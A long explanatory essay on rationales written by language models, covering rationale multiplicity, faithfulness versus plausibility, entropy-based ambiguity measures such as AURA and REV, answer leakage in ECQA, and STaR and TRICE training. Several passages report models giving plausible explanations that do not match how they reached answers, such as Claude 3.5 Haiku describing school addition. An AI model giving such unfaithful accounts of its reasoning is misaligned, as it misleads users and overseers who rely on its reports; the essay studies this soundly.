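A model that draws its words at random from its predicted probabilities can also give several rationales for one answer. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 1,024 rationales from Google's PaLM-540B for each of a few example questions and kept those that led to the right answer. One question was whether passengers could use an Oyster card, London's prepaid travel card, at Epsom station. One rationale was that Epsom was not part of the Oyster network. Another was that the card was for public transport in London and Epsom was in Surrey, which leaves the reader to infer that the card does not work there.

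Many sampled rationales differ only in wording. When PaLM was asked whether children who were smiling at a camera were frowning, it once wrote "Smiling and waving is not frowning" and another time wrote that smiling and frowning are opposites. A set of sampled rationales can therefore contain far more different texts than different reasons.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate differences in strategy from differences in phrasing in mathematical solutions. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem, or their point of view, such as using coordinates instead of classical geometry. When two people judged each of 80 pairs of solutions by this definition, they agreed on 80 percent. Standard measures of textual difference did poorly. In one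 example, they rated two versions of the same method as more different than two solutions that used different methods.

Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. Sixteen correct solutions from a model with 3 billion parameters covered an average of 2.3 approaches, and sixteen from a model with 7 billion covered 2.0. The researchers had chosen problems with at least three workable approaches, so the solutions usually left some out.

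Stronger models can supply more approaches when asked. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected human solutions to 80 competition problems and found 217 distinct strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. One strategy is to count by the colour of the missing cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Another is to pair each tower of eight with the tower of nine made by adding the missing cube on top. There are 9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260 towers of nine, so there are as many towers of eight.

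When each model was asked once for several strategies per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 184 valid ones in total, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 152, GPT-5.4 gave 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 110. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of the human reference set, but that set pools the solutions of a whole online community, while each total comes from a single model. Together, the four models found 225 strategies, slightly more than the community's 217. Of these, 175 were in the human set and 50 were not.

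These totals depend on what counts as one strategy. For the towers, GPT-5.4 started with all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those that used too many of some colour. The study counted this as the same strategy as adding up three cases, but someone else might reasonably count it as a third. People may likewise disagree over whether trial division and the difference of squares are one rationale for 91 or two.

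Readers usually see only one of the rationales a model could have given, and it may not be typical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compares a model's greedy rationale, written by always picking the most probable next token, with randomly sampled rationales. On school arithmetic problems, the greedy rationale was often no more common among the samples than other correct rationales, and sometimes it was less common.

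### Why a convincing rationale does not identify the model's reason

The rationale 7 × 13 = 91 is equally convincing whether a model got its answer by trial division, by the difference of squares or from memory, because its plausibility depends on the arithmetic and the reader, not on how the model got the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly notes that different models may give different but equally valid explanations for the same prompt.

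The rationale could still be evidence of the model's method, if the model writes it more often after using that method than after using another. Let r₁ be the rationale from trial division and r₂ the one from the difference of squares. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees r₁ should update as follows:

P(used r₁ | wrote r₁) / P(used r₂ | wrote r₁) = [P(wrote r₁ | used r₁) / P(wrote r₁ | used r₂)] × [P(used r₁) / P(used r₂)]

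If the model writes "7 × 13 = 91" 95 percent of the time after trial division and 90 percent of the time after using the difference of squares, the first ratio on the right is only about 1.06, so the rationale provides almost no evidence about which method the model used. The formula has no term for how convincing the rationale is.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is better understood as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. If developers train a model by rewarding it for convincing readers, it will tend to give the valid rationale readers find most convincing, whether or not it used that rationale to reach its answer.

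The corrupt minister with the sugar tax likewise had a good reason that was not the reason she acted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson argued that only causation can account for the difference between having a reason and acting on it, so explaining an action by a reason is a form of causal explanation. If he is right, someone who wants to know which reason led to the model's answer needs evidence about causes, which the quality of the argument does not provide. There may also be more than one such reason, since a model may combine several.

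Psychologists have shown that people, too, can give convincing reasons that did not determine their choices. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with one they rejected, and many people then explain why they preferred the replacement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the researchers could detect the mismatch because they had recorded the original choice independently. A report can also be partly accurate and partly constructed. In a 2021 experiment the paper describes, people's reports reflected both their own decision and misleading feedback about it, and the feedback mattered more when the internal evidence was weak.

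Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it described the school method of addition after partly using something like a lookup table. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models use another method, representing numbers as points on a helix and adding them with a "Clock" algorithm. The school method would be an equally convincing explanation of all these models' right answers.

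#### What better evidence would look like

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) proposes judging evidence that an explanation is accurate by asking whether a mere rationalizer, such as a system that learns the decision and then writes a plausible reason, would pass the same test. The paper concerns models that explain people's decisions, but the standard also applies to models that explain their own answers. A rationalizer that knew only that 91 is not prime could easily write "7 × 13 = 91", so testing how convincing the rationale is would not rule one out.

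An omission is also inconclusive. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that when an explanation doesn't mention a known influence, the computation that produced the explanation may have ignored the influence or used it without naming it. So a model that never mentions the difference of squares may still have used it.

Related questions can help identify which reason a model used when the possible reasons lead to different results. For example, 8,633 = 93² − 4² = 89 × 97. A search for a difference of squares succeeds on its first try, 93, which is the first whole number whose square exceeds 8,633, whereas trial division has to go through 24 primes to reach 89. For 8,637 = 3 × 2,879, trial division succeeds with the second prime, but the search for squares has to try 1,349 numbers to reach 1,441² − 1,438². If a model without a calculator could factorise many numbers like 8,633 but few like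 8,637, that would be good evidence that it uses the difference of squares, regardless of the method given in its rationales. It could still have answered the question about 91 from memory.

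## Can the ambiguity of a rationale be measured?

If a rationale leaves open which answer it supports, its readers should still be uncertain about the answer. Researchers usually express this kind of uncertainty as entropy, but most of the measures they have proposed for rationales also depend on other factors, such as how hard the question is or how much a model's explanations vary.

### Entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

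The informativeness of an outcome with probability p is −log p. It is zero for an outcome that was certain, and it grows as the outcome becomes less probable. Entropy is the average informativeness of all the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one answer is certain, 0.69 nats when two answers are equally probable, and 1.39 nats when four are.

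A reader who knows only that a positive whole number below 100 is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5 should give "prime" a probability of 22/26, or about 0.85, which makes the entropy 0.43 nats. If the reader then learns that the number is 7 × 13, the entropy falls to 0.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes entropy in this way for a model that checks a claim against two passages of evidence. It converts the model's scores for "true", "false" and "not enough information" into probabilities, so the entropy lies between 0 and 1.10 nats. A high value shows that the model is uncertain, but doesn't show whether the passages are unclear or the model is bad at interpreting them.

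Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and epistemic if it comes from the limitations of the model. More training examples can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. The 0.43 nats are aleatoric for a reader who knows only that a number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, because 4 of the 26 such numbers are not prime, no matter how many the reader studies. A reader who doesn't know that proportion also has epistemic uncertainty, which studying more numbers would reduce. The label "aleatoric" depends on what the reader knows, since anyone who knows the number itself can remove the uncertainty by dividing it by 7.

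The entropy of a single model's answer combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but comparing several models can help separate them. If two models both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, their agreement suggests that the evidence is inconclusive and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives "yes" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, their average is also 0.5, which has the same entropy, 0.69 nats. But each model's own entropy is only 0.06 nats, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the difference between the models. The uncertainty is mostly epistemic because at least one of the two probabilities doesn't fit the evidence.

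### Kim's measure

Kim (2025), in *How Ambiguous Are the Rationales for Natural Language Reasoning?*, uses entropy to measure ambiguity by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions read a question, its answer options and the rationales, and give each option a probability. Kim takes the probability of an answer from the fine-tuned model and its informativeness from the untuned one. As a formula, this is:

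h(a) = −P_tuned(a) log P_untuned(a)

A rationale counts as ambiguous if its score is at or above the average for the whole data set. Every data set has at least one such score, so the method would find ambiguous rationales even in a collection where every rationale was perfectly clear.

The score covers a single answer. Summing it over all the options makes it comparable with ordinary entropy and shows what it responds to:

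−Σ P_tuned(a) log P_untuned(a) = H(P_tuned) + D(P_tuned ‖ P_untuned)

The first term on the right is the fine-tuned model's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far fine-tuning moved those probabilities.

Suppose a question has four options, to which the untuned model gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05. After fine-tuning, the model gives the first option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The total is 2.97 nats, of which 0.17 comes from the fine-tuned model's uncertainty and 2.80 from the difference between the two versions. If both versions instead give every option 0.25, their uncertainty is as high as possible, but the total is only 1.39 nats. The measure can therefore be higher for a confident change of answer than for real ambiguity.

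*AURA* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, has a longer formula. For the predicted answer, with p as the untuned model's probability and q as the fine-tuned model's, the score is:

H = −q log(1 − p) − (1 − q) log p

This formula has the opposite fault. It gives the change of mind a very low score, but gives a high score when both versions are confident of the same answer:

| Case with four options | Entropy of the fine-tuned model | Summed product | *AURA* formula |
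|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions give every option 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| Fine-tuning raises an option from 0.05 to 0.97 | 0.17 | 2.97 | 0.14 |
| Both versions give the same option 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.40 |

Kim notes that the score in *AURA* rises steeply when the two versions' beliefs are close, but also describes the high-scoring cases as "unlearned or underlearned". That description doesn't fit an answer that both versions give a probability of 0.97. Of the three measures, only ordinary entropy ranks the undecided case highest.

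None of these scores measures the rationale alone, because the model is also given the question and the options. In one of Kim's examples, the question is what people aim to do at work, and the model is given a separate rationale for each of five options. Two of the rationales are "People aim to complete their job" and "People aim to kill animals at work". Each rationale clearly supports one option, so none of them leaves its answer ambiguous. The model still has to choose the most plausible one, and it may be uncertain because the question is hard or because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Scoring the same questions without their rationales would show how much of the uncertainty was already there.

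### A second model for the ambiguous cases

AURA is also the name of Kim's method for answering questions with ambiguous rationales. It builds on Wang and colleagues' PINTO pipeline, in which a small model, T5, reads the rationales and chooses an option. To discourage T5 from ignoring the rationales, Wang and colleagues also train it to be less confident when they hide the rationale or replace 30 percent of its words with random ones. In these cases, they take a small share ε from the right answer's target probability of 1 and spread it evenly over all the options.

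The training made T5 rely more on the rationales, but still not much. When Wang and colleagues supplied rationales written for a different question, accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option commonsense questions, and by 1.55 points on OpenBookQA. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 0.88 and 0.35 points. If irrelevant rationales make so little difference to T5's answers, its uncertainty about an answer probably depends more on the question than on the rationales.

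AURA adds a second T5 model:

1. Train T5 on all the questions, using damaged rationales and softened targets as in PINTO.
2. Score every case by comparing this model with the untuned T5.
3. Train a fresh copy of the untuned T5 on the ambiguous cases only, with intact rationales and a target of 1 for the right answer.
4. Use the second model's answers in place of the first model's for ambiguous cases.

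Kim describes the last step as selecting one of two models according to ambiguity, as replacing the first predictions with new ones, and as ensemble learning. The first two descriptions are compatible, and a program could follow them at test time because the score uses the predicted answer rather than the correct one. But an ensemble would normally combine both models' answers to every question. It is also unclear whether the threshold at test time is the average score of the training questions or of the test questions. If it is the test average, the answer to one question can depend on which other questions are in the test.

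#### Results

AURA was more accurate than PINTO on all four question sets:

| Question set | T5 without rationales | PINTO | AURA | Gain over PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.68% | 61.67% | 67.13% | 5.46 |
| StrategyQA | 58.12% | 60.87% | 76.35% | 15.48 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.85% | 58.85% | 65.89% | 7.04 |
| QASC (eight options) | 35.58% | 37.82% | 40.82% | 3.00 |
| Average | 52.06% | 54.80% | 62.55% | 7.75 |

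The results table in *AURA* gives the average gain as 7.04, apparently repeating the OpenBookQA figure, but the text correctly gives 7.75. StrategyQA accounts for half of that average. Kim also reports that AURA beat the much larger GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA by 3.63 points, based on a GPT-3 score of 63.50 percent. Wang and colleagues give that score as 73.50 percent, which would put GPT-3 more than 6 points ahead of AURA.

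In the transfer tests, Kim trained the models on one question set and tested them on another. AURA beat PINTO by an average of 10.24 points over five pairs of sets. The gains were about 15 points in the three pairs that included OpenBookQA, 4.45 points from QASC to CommonsenseQA, and 0.95 points from CommonsenseQA to QASC. Kim follows Wang and colleagues in treating good transfer as a sign that a model uses its rationales faithfully. Good transfer is weak evidence of this, since it can also happen because the two sets need similar knowledge. Both methods, and T5 without any rationales, did better on QASC after training on CommonsenseQA than after training on QASC itself.

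#### Would any second model have helped?

Kim tested parts of AURA separately on CommonsenseQA. Without the second model, accuracy was 61.67 percent, the same as PINTO's. When the second model started from the first one instead of from the untuned T5, accuracy was 61.31 percent, so AURA's gain over PINTO disappeared. Giving the first model more training on the selected cases therefore doesn't explain that gain.

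A fresh second model might have helped no matter how Kim chose its training cases. One could test this by training it on a random selection of the same size, or on the cases where the first model had the highest ordinary entropy. The ablation includes neither comparison, so it doesn't show that the ambiguity score contributed to the gain. The *AURA* formula may not select hard cases, since it gives its highest scores to answers that both versions are confident about.

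The second model's accuracy is also puzzling, because on its own it answered 21.95 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, barely better than guessing among five options. It can improve the combined result only if it does much better on the ambiguous questions than on the rest, or if the first model gets almost all the ambiguous questions wrong. Separate scores for the ambiguous questions would show which was the case.

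Kim argues that the uncertainty is aleatoric because accuracy levels off as the amount of training data grows. But accuracy can also level off because a model is too small to learn more, and Kim counts shortcomings in a model's parameters as epistemic. AURA raised accuracy without new data or better rationales, so at least some of the uncertainty must have come from the model or its training.

### Human rationales and leakage

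Kim also compared the machine-written rationales for CommonsenseQA with human ones from a collection called ECQA:

| Training method | Rationales in training | Accuracy with machine rationales at test | Accuracy with human rationales at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Machine | 59.48% | 81.92% |
| Standard | Human | 64.01% | 86.21% |
| AURA | Machine | 67.13% | 86.81% |
| AURA | Human | 69.47% | 88.42% |

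With standard training, human rationales raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points when used in training and by 22 when used at test time. Kim concludes that anyone with only a few good rationales should save them for test time.

The human rationales may have helped so much because they gave away the answers, a problem called leakage. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had people examine 120 ECQA rationales, and a majority judged that 83.3 percent of them leaked the right answer. Agreement between the judges was low, but a more objective test gave a similar result. When people saw the options and an ECQA rationale but not the question, they picked the right answer for 78 of 100 questions. One rationale from CoS-E, an older collection, is that Mexico is among the largest coffee producers. The question is where in Spanish-speaking North America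 to get a great cup of coffee, but readers can guess the answer without seeing it because the options are "mildred's coffee shop", "mexico", "diner", "kitchen" and "canteen".

The order of sentences in ECQA rationales also leaks the answer, because the rationales explain the right option first and then reject the others. Sun and colleagues trained T5 with the original rationales for 5 percent of its training questions. It scored 93.94 percent when the sentences in the test rationales were in order and 76.66 percent when they were shuffled. The sentences themselves still leak the answer after shuffling. T5 trained with shuffled rationales for all its questions scored 96.56 percent when tested with shuffled rationales, but only 38.08 percent when tested without any. T5 trained without rationales scored 57.00 percent when tested without them.

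To separate leakage from useful knowledge, Sun and colleagues sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand and compared T5 before and after it had trained with rationales for 5 percent of its questions. Accuracy rose from 47 to 89 percent when the test rationales leaked the answer and added no background knowledge. It rose from 41 to 60 percent when they added knowledge without leaking the answer, although there were only 59 such rationales. With rationales that did neither, such as "This word is most relevant", accuracy still rose from 46 to 55 percent, so part of every gain probably came from T5 getting used to the extra text. Background knowledge did help, but much less than leakage.

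These experiments don't prove that leakage caused Kim's gain of 22 points, but they used the same human rationales and the same kind of model. Leakage could also explain why training with human rationales worsened transfer to QASC, where PINTO's accuracy fell from 42.25 to 34.83 percent and AURA's from 43.20 to 35.56 percent. A model that has learned to look for the answer in the rationale will do badly when the rationales at test time don't reveal it.

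Leakage makes low entropy an unreliable sign of a rationale's quality. For example, "91 is not prime" leaves no doubt about which answer it supports but gives no reason for that answer. Leakage is not a fault in a rationale meant for people, though, because they expect an explanation to lead to its answer.

### How much does a rationale add?

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, propose a measure that gives no credit for merely restating the answer. They first combine the question and the answer into a sentence, b, that adds no reason. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train a model g to predict the answer y from b and the rationale r together, and a model g′ to predict it from b alone. The score is:

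REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

A positive score means the rationale supports the answer with new information, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it doesn't support the answer. If the question is "Is 91 prime?" and the answer is "no", the rationale "91 is not prime" should score about 0, and "7 × 13 = 91" should have a positive score.

Human rationales had an average REV of 0.79 for ECQA, 0.24 for CoS-E and 0.08 for e-SNLI, where many rationales just repeat the two sentences with "implies" between them. With natural logarithms, 0.79 means that adding the rationale typically multiplied the probability of the answer by 2.2. When people judged rationales from four sources for 230 ECQA questions, they ranked the sources in the same order as REV did. Two older measures, based on how much a rationale improves a model's accuracy, ranked the sources differently and gave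 high scores to sentences like the one about mushrooms.

Because b already contains the answer, g′ mainly has to find the answer in the sentence. A rationale could help just by repeating the right word. Chen and colleagues checked for this using sentences that contained the answer but were unrelated to the question, and REV penalised these sentences.

REV measures how much a rationale supports an answer and adds new information, whether or not that information is true. The false statement "91 is divisible by 3" could score well as a rationale for "no". On commonsense questions, GPT-3 was right 77 percent of the time and Google's LaMDA 59 percent, but their rationales had similar average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99. Chen and colleagues state that REV ignores factual accuracy and can give a high score to a rationale that supports a wrong answer.

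### How much do a model's explanations vary?

Another approach is to have a model explain the same answer several times and compare the explanations. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each explanation into a graph. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to answer, answers them, and connects the answers into a path from the question to the conclusion. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other, and replacing a step counts as a smaller change if the new step has a similar meaning. The uncertainty score is the variance of the distances between all pairs of graphs.

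The variance of the distances between explanations is an odd measure of ambiguity. If ten explanations are all the same distance d from one another, the variance is 0, just as it would be for ten identical explanations. If a model instead gives two explanations five times each, and the two are a distance d apart, the variance is about 0.25d². The score is therefore higher for two explanations than for ten equally different ones. The average distance would not have this problem.

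Da and colleagues compared the score with the truncation test, their measure of faithfulness. More uncertain explanations should be less faithful, so the correlation should be negative. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, it was −0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B and −0.35 for GPT-4o-mini, but +0.12 for Phi-4. The score had the strongest negative correlation in only six of the ten combinations of model and question set in the main results, although Da and colleagues say that it consistently outperformed four alternatives.

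Even a better version of this score would measure multiplicity, not ambiguity. A model would seem uncertain if it showed that 91 is not prime by trial division on one attempt and by the difference of squares on the next, although both rationales are conclusive, and it would seem certain if it always wrote "91 is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5", which doesn't settle whether 91 is prime.

### How confident is the model in its explanation?

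The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the model. The prompt in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) asks for the probability that the model's answer is wrong, which measures uncertainty about the answer, not the rationale. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked about the explanation instead. Three OpenAI models, up to GPT-4, stated their confidence in either each step of a chain of thought or a list of the question's most important words. This confidence averaged 94.46 percent over five question sets and was often 100 percent, so it did little to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

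Tanneru and colleagues also estimated confidence by probing, or checking whether the explanation stays the same under small changes. They either reworded each question in ten ways or kept the question and drew five random responses. For chains of thought, they treated agreement between explanations as a sign of confidence, and measured it as the share of steps in either explanation that had a matching step in the other.

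They report that explanations were more consistent when the answers were right, but their statistical tests only partly support this. The difference was significant in 4 of 20 comparisons, all for InstructGPT on arithmetic word problems. None of the ten comparisons for GPT-3.5 showed a significant difference. They also report that question sets with more consistent explanations tended to have more faithful ones. For chains of thought, this trend rests on five question sets, and one of them did not fit.

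Using consistency to measure ambiguity has the same weakness as using it in the graph method. Consistency measures whether a model repeats itself, but a model can repeat an inconclusive or false argument.

### What can a statistical guarantee cover?

Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, offer a guarantee instead of an estimate, but for a much narrower kind of explanation. A model gives every word in a medical question an importance score between 0 and 1, and the explanation is the set of words that score at least 1 − λ. Human annotators have marked the words they consider essential. The loss for a question is the share of those words that the set misses:

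loss = 1 − (essential words in the set) / (all essential words)

The method sets λ using n questions that annotators have already marked. It takes the smallest value that keeps the average loss on those questions at or below α − (1 − α)/n, where α is the loss the user will accept. The expected loss on a new question is then at most α, provided that the new question is exchangeable with the marked ones, meaning roughly that it comes from the same source. The guarantee holds even if the model's importance scores are poor, because λ can rise until the set includes enough words, but the sets are then larger and less useful.

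Li and Huai tested the method with α at 0.45 and 0.8, which guarantee that the sets contain on average at least 55 and 20 percent of the essential words, respectively. For a question about a knee injury, the set had six words, including "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting", which the annotators had also marked. A doctor could use such a set to see which details matter, but it contains no argument. For "Is 91 prime?", the essential words would presumably be "91" and "prime", and a guarantee about them would not show whether the model's rationale was 7 × 13 = 91 or the false rule about numbers ending in 1.

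### Hiding the question and the answer

A more direct way to measure ambiguity is to show readers only the rationale and the options, and see which answer they choose. Sun and colleagues did this to detect leakage, and Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency in a similar way, with a model as the reader. The entropy of the readers' choices is 0 if they all choose the same answer and 0.69 nats if they divide evenly between two.

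Before running such a test, researchers would have to remove statements of the answer from the rationales, or "91 is not prime" would get a perfect score. They would have to leave the rest intact, because some rationales, like the one about the hamburger with friends, make sense only alongside the question. For these, they could show readers the question too and compare their choices with those of people who saw only the question. If most people already know the answer, researchers would learn little about the rationale from this comparison.

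The result would still depend on what the readers already know. The test would give "91 is divisible by 3" an entropy close to 0, because nearly everyone would infer "no". That is the right result for ambiguity, but someone still has to check whether the rationale is true.

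## How do several valid rationales make training uncertain?

A rationale can be part of a model's input or its target during training, and this determines which predictions are uncertain. If the model is given rationales as input, an unclear one adds noise and makes the predicted answer uncertain. A model trained to write rationales has to predict their text. When its training data contain several valid rationales for the same question, it can't predict which one will come next, even if it predicts the answer with certainty.

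The T5 models in Kim's AURA read machine-written rationales to choose answers and never write any themselves. But Kim partly blames the diversity of rationales for the models' difficulties, which conflates reading rationales with writing them. Diversity alone need not confuse a model that reads rationales, because T5 could be certain of the answer after reading any one of several sound rationales.

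### Uncertain about the rationale, certain of the answer

Developers who fine-tune a model to write rationales usually minimise its cross-entropy loss. For each training text, this is −ln m, where m is the probability the model gave that text. Suppose half of the rationales for "Is 91 prime?" use trial division and half use the difference of squares, always in the same words. If the model gives them probabilities m₁ and m₂, its expected loss on the choice of rationale is:

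−0.5 ln m₁ − 0.5 ln m₂

A model reaches the lowest possible loss, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats, only by giving each rationale a probability of 0.5. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20 nats. A model that always wrote "7 × 13 = 91" would have an infinite loss, even though its rationales would be sound and its answers right.

The answer doesn't have to add to this loss, because the model can give "no" a probability of 1 after either rationale, and −ln 1 is 0. More training data can't reduce the remaining 0.69 nats, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, but it is only about which of two good rationales to write.

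Differences in wording raise the loss in the same way. If each of the two rationales appears in four equally common phrasings, the minimum loss is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and two-thirds of that comes from the phrasing. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) suggest that fine-tuning on human-written rationales may emphasise style over substance, because specifying how someone expresses an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself.

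### Adding up the rationales

Many question sets contain right answers but no rationales. Researchers can still use them to train a model to write rationales, by treating the rationale as a latent variable, one that the data do not record. The probability of an answer a to a question q is then a sum over every rationale r that the model could write:

p(a | q) = Σ_r p(r | q) p(a | q, r)

Suppose that a model has only four possible rationales for "Is 91 prime?":

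| Rationale | Sound? | Answer | Probability | Weight given the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 13 = 91 | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 91 = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) | Yes | No | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Numbers ending in 1 are never prime | No | No | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime | No | Yes | 0.2 | 0 |

The probability of "no" is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the loss on the right answer is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. The loss would fall to 0 if the model wrote only rationales that end in "no", however often it wrote each one. Unlike training on the text of the rationales, training on the answer alone therefore doesn't penalise a model for having several valid rationales.

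In this example, each rationale leads to one answer with certainty. Phan and colleagues assume the same, because "a good rationale should leave no ambiguity about the correct answer". In practice, their program reads the answer from a closing sentence such as "The answer is (a)", so every finished rationale is unambiguous, even one whose argument supports a different answer or none.

#### Deriving the gradient

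Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that most rapidly increases the log probability of the right answer, a*. This direction is the gradient, written ∇. If the program simply reads the answer from the rationale, only p(r | q) depends on the parameters, so:

∇ log p(a* | q) = Σ_r p(a* | q, r) ∇p(r | q) / p(a* | q)

The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. Substituting this gives:

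∇ log p(a* | q) = Σ_r [p(r | q) p(a* | q, r) / p(a* | q)] ∇ log p(r | q)

By Bayes' rule, the expression in square brackets is the probability of the rationale given the right answer:

∇ log p(a* | q) = Σ_r p(r | q, a*) ∇ log p(r | q)

Each term pushes the parameters towards making one rationale more probable, and its weight determines how strongly. For 91, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for trial division, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the difference of squares and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for the false rule. Training therefore reinforces the false rule too. A single step may not change the probabilities in exactly these proportions, because the same parameters produce all the rationales. But if training continues until the model's rationales match the weights, the model will use the false rule 12.5 percent of the time instead of 10. Every rationale will then end in "no" and the loss will be 0, so training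 will not discourage the false rule.

*In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) treats p(r | q, a*) as an ideal "teacher", because this distribution gives the rationales a model would write if it already knew the right answer. For 91, one in eight of this teacher's rationales would state the false rule.

Nobody can calculate the sum exactly for a real model because there are far too many possible rationales, as *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out. If a model chooses each token from 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Practical methods therefore use a small number of rationales that the model generates.

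### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced a simple way to do this, the Self-Taught Reasoner:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, and have it write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer and discard the others.
3. For each question the model got wrong, put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and have the model write another rationale. Keep this rationale if it ends in the right answer, but remove the hint from the prompt.
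4. Fine-tune the original model on all the rationales kept.
5. Repeat the process with the newly trained model until accuracy stops improving.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalization. Without it, the model would learn nothing from the questions it gets wrong. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to add numbers, and rationalization raised its accuracy on two-digit sums from less than 1 percent to 32 percent in one round. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 72.5 percent with STaR, compared with 60.0 percent after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

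Rationalization gives the model the correct answer as a hint, has it write a post-hoc rationale, and then trains it to write that rationale before its answer. This can work well for sums, where knowing the right total helps the model find the right steps. For a commonsense question, the model may just justify whichever option the hint gives.

Steps 2 and 3 check only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones, but they also show exceptions. One question was what a small dog would bark up after a squirrel ran home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, which is true but irrelevant, and correctly answered "tree". Another question was where Billy might be if he had bought coffee and was waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport,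 then chose "train station", the official answer. Zelikman and colleagues think the model had learned from the hints to expect a particular answer regardless of the argument.

STaR limits such cases by keeping only the model's greedy rationale for each question. For 91, that would probably be trial division, so the false rule would not enter the training data. But if the false rule were the most probable rationale, STaR would train on it alone. Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to get more variety, but the model then reached right answers through wrong reasoning more often. In arithmetic, its written steps eventually became meaningless and it stopped improving. They also warn that questions with two options produce many poor rationales, since a guess is right half the time.

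### TRICE

TRICE, the method that Phan and colleagues propose, follows the gradient more closely:

1. For each question, store a rationale that the model wrote with the right answer as a hint.
2. Take a batch of questions, and have the current model write a new rationale for each one without the hint.
3. If a new rationale reaches the right answer, replace the stored one with it. Otherwise, keep the old one.
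4. Adjust the parameters to make the stored rationales more probable, skipping any that don't reach the right answer.
5. Repeat with another batch.

If the model's parameters stayed fixed, the stored rationale for 91 would in the long run be trial division 62.5 percent of the time, the difference of squares 25 percent and the false rule 12.5 percent. These percentages are the rationales' weights in the gradient. A fuller version of TRICE also lowers the probability of new rationales that reach a wrong answer, and does so more strongly as the model becomes more accurate.

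TRICE gives more weight to hard questions than STaR does. If p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, STaR approximately maximises the average of p, whereas TRICE maximises the average of log p. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so STaR weights each question by an extra factor of p. A question the model gets right 1 percent of the time therefore gets one-eightieth of the weight of a question it gets right 80 percent of the time. TRICE removes the factor of p, but it still needs an average of 100 attempts to find a new rationale for the harder question.

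TRICE keeps drawing new rationales for each question, whereas STaR trains repeatedly on a fixed set. When Phan and colleagues applied STaR to 27 difficult tasks, the final loss per rationale was below 0.01 on 19 of them. With two equally common rationales per question, the loss could not have fallen below 0.69, so the model had evidently memorised a single rationale for each.

With Google's PaLM 2-M, TRICE averaged 72.8 percent on those 27 tasks and STaR averaged 62.0 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, TRICE scored 74.7 percent and STaR scored 53.5 percent. A simpler method draws four rationales per question and trains on those that reach the right answer. Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperformed this method too, which is true of the 27 tasks but not of GSM8K, where the simpler method scored 77.9 percent.

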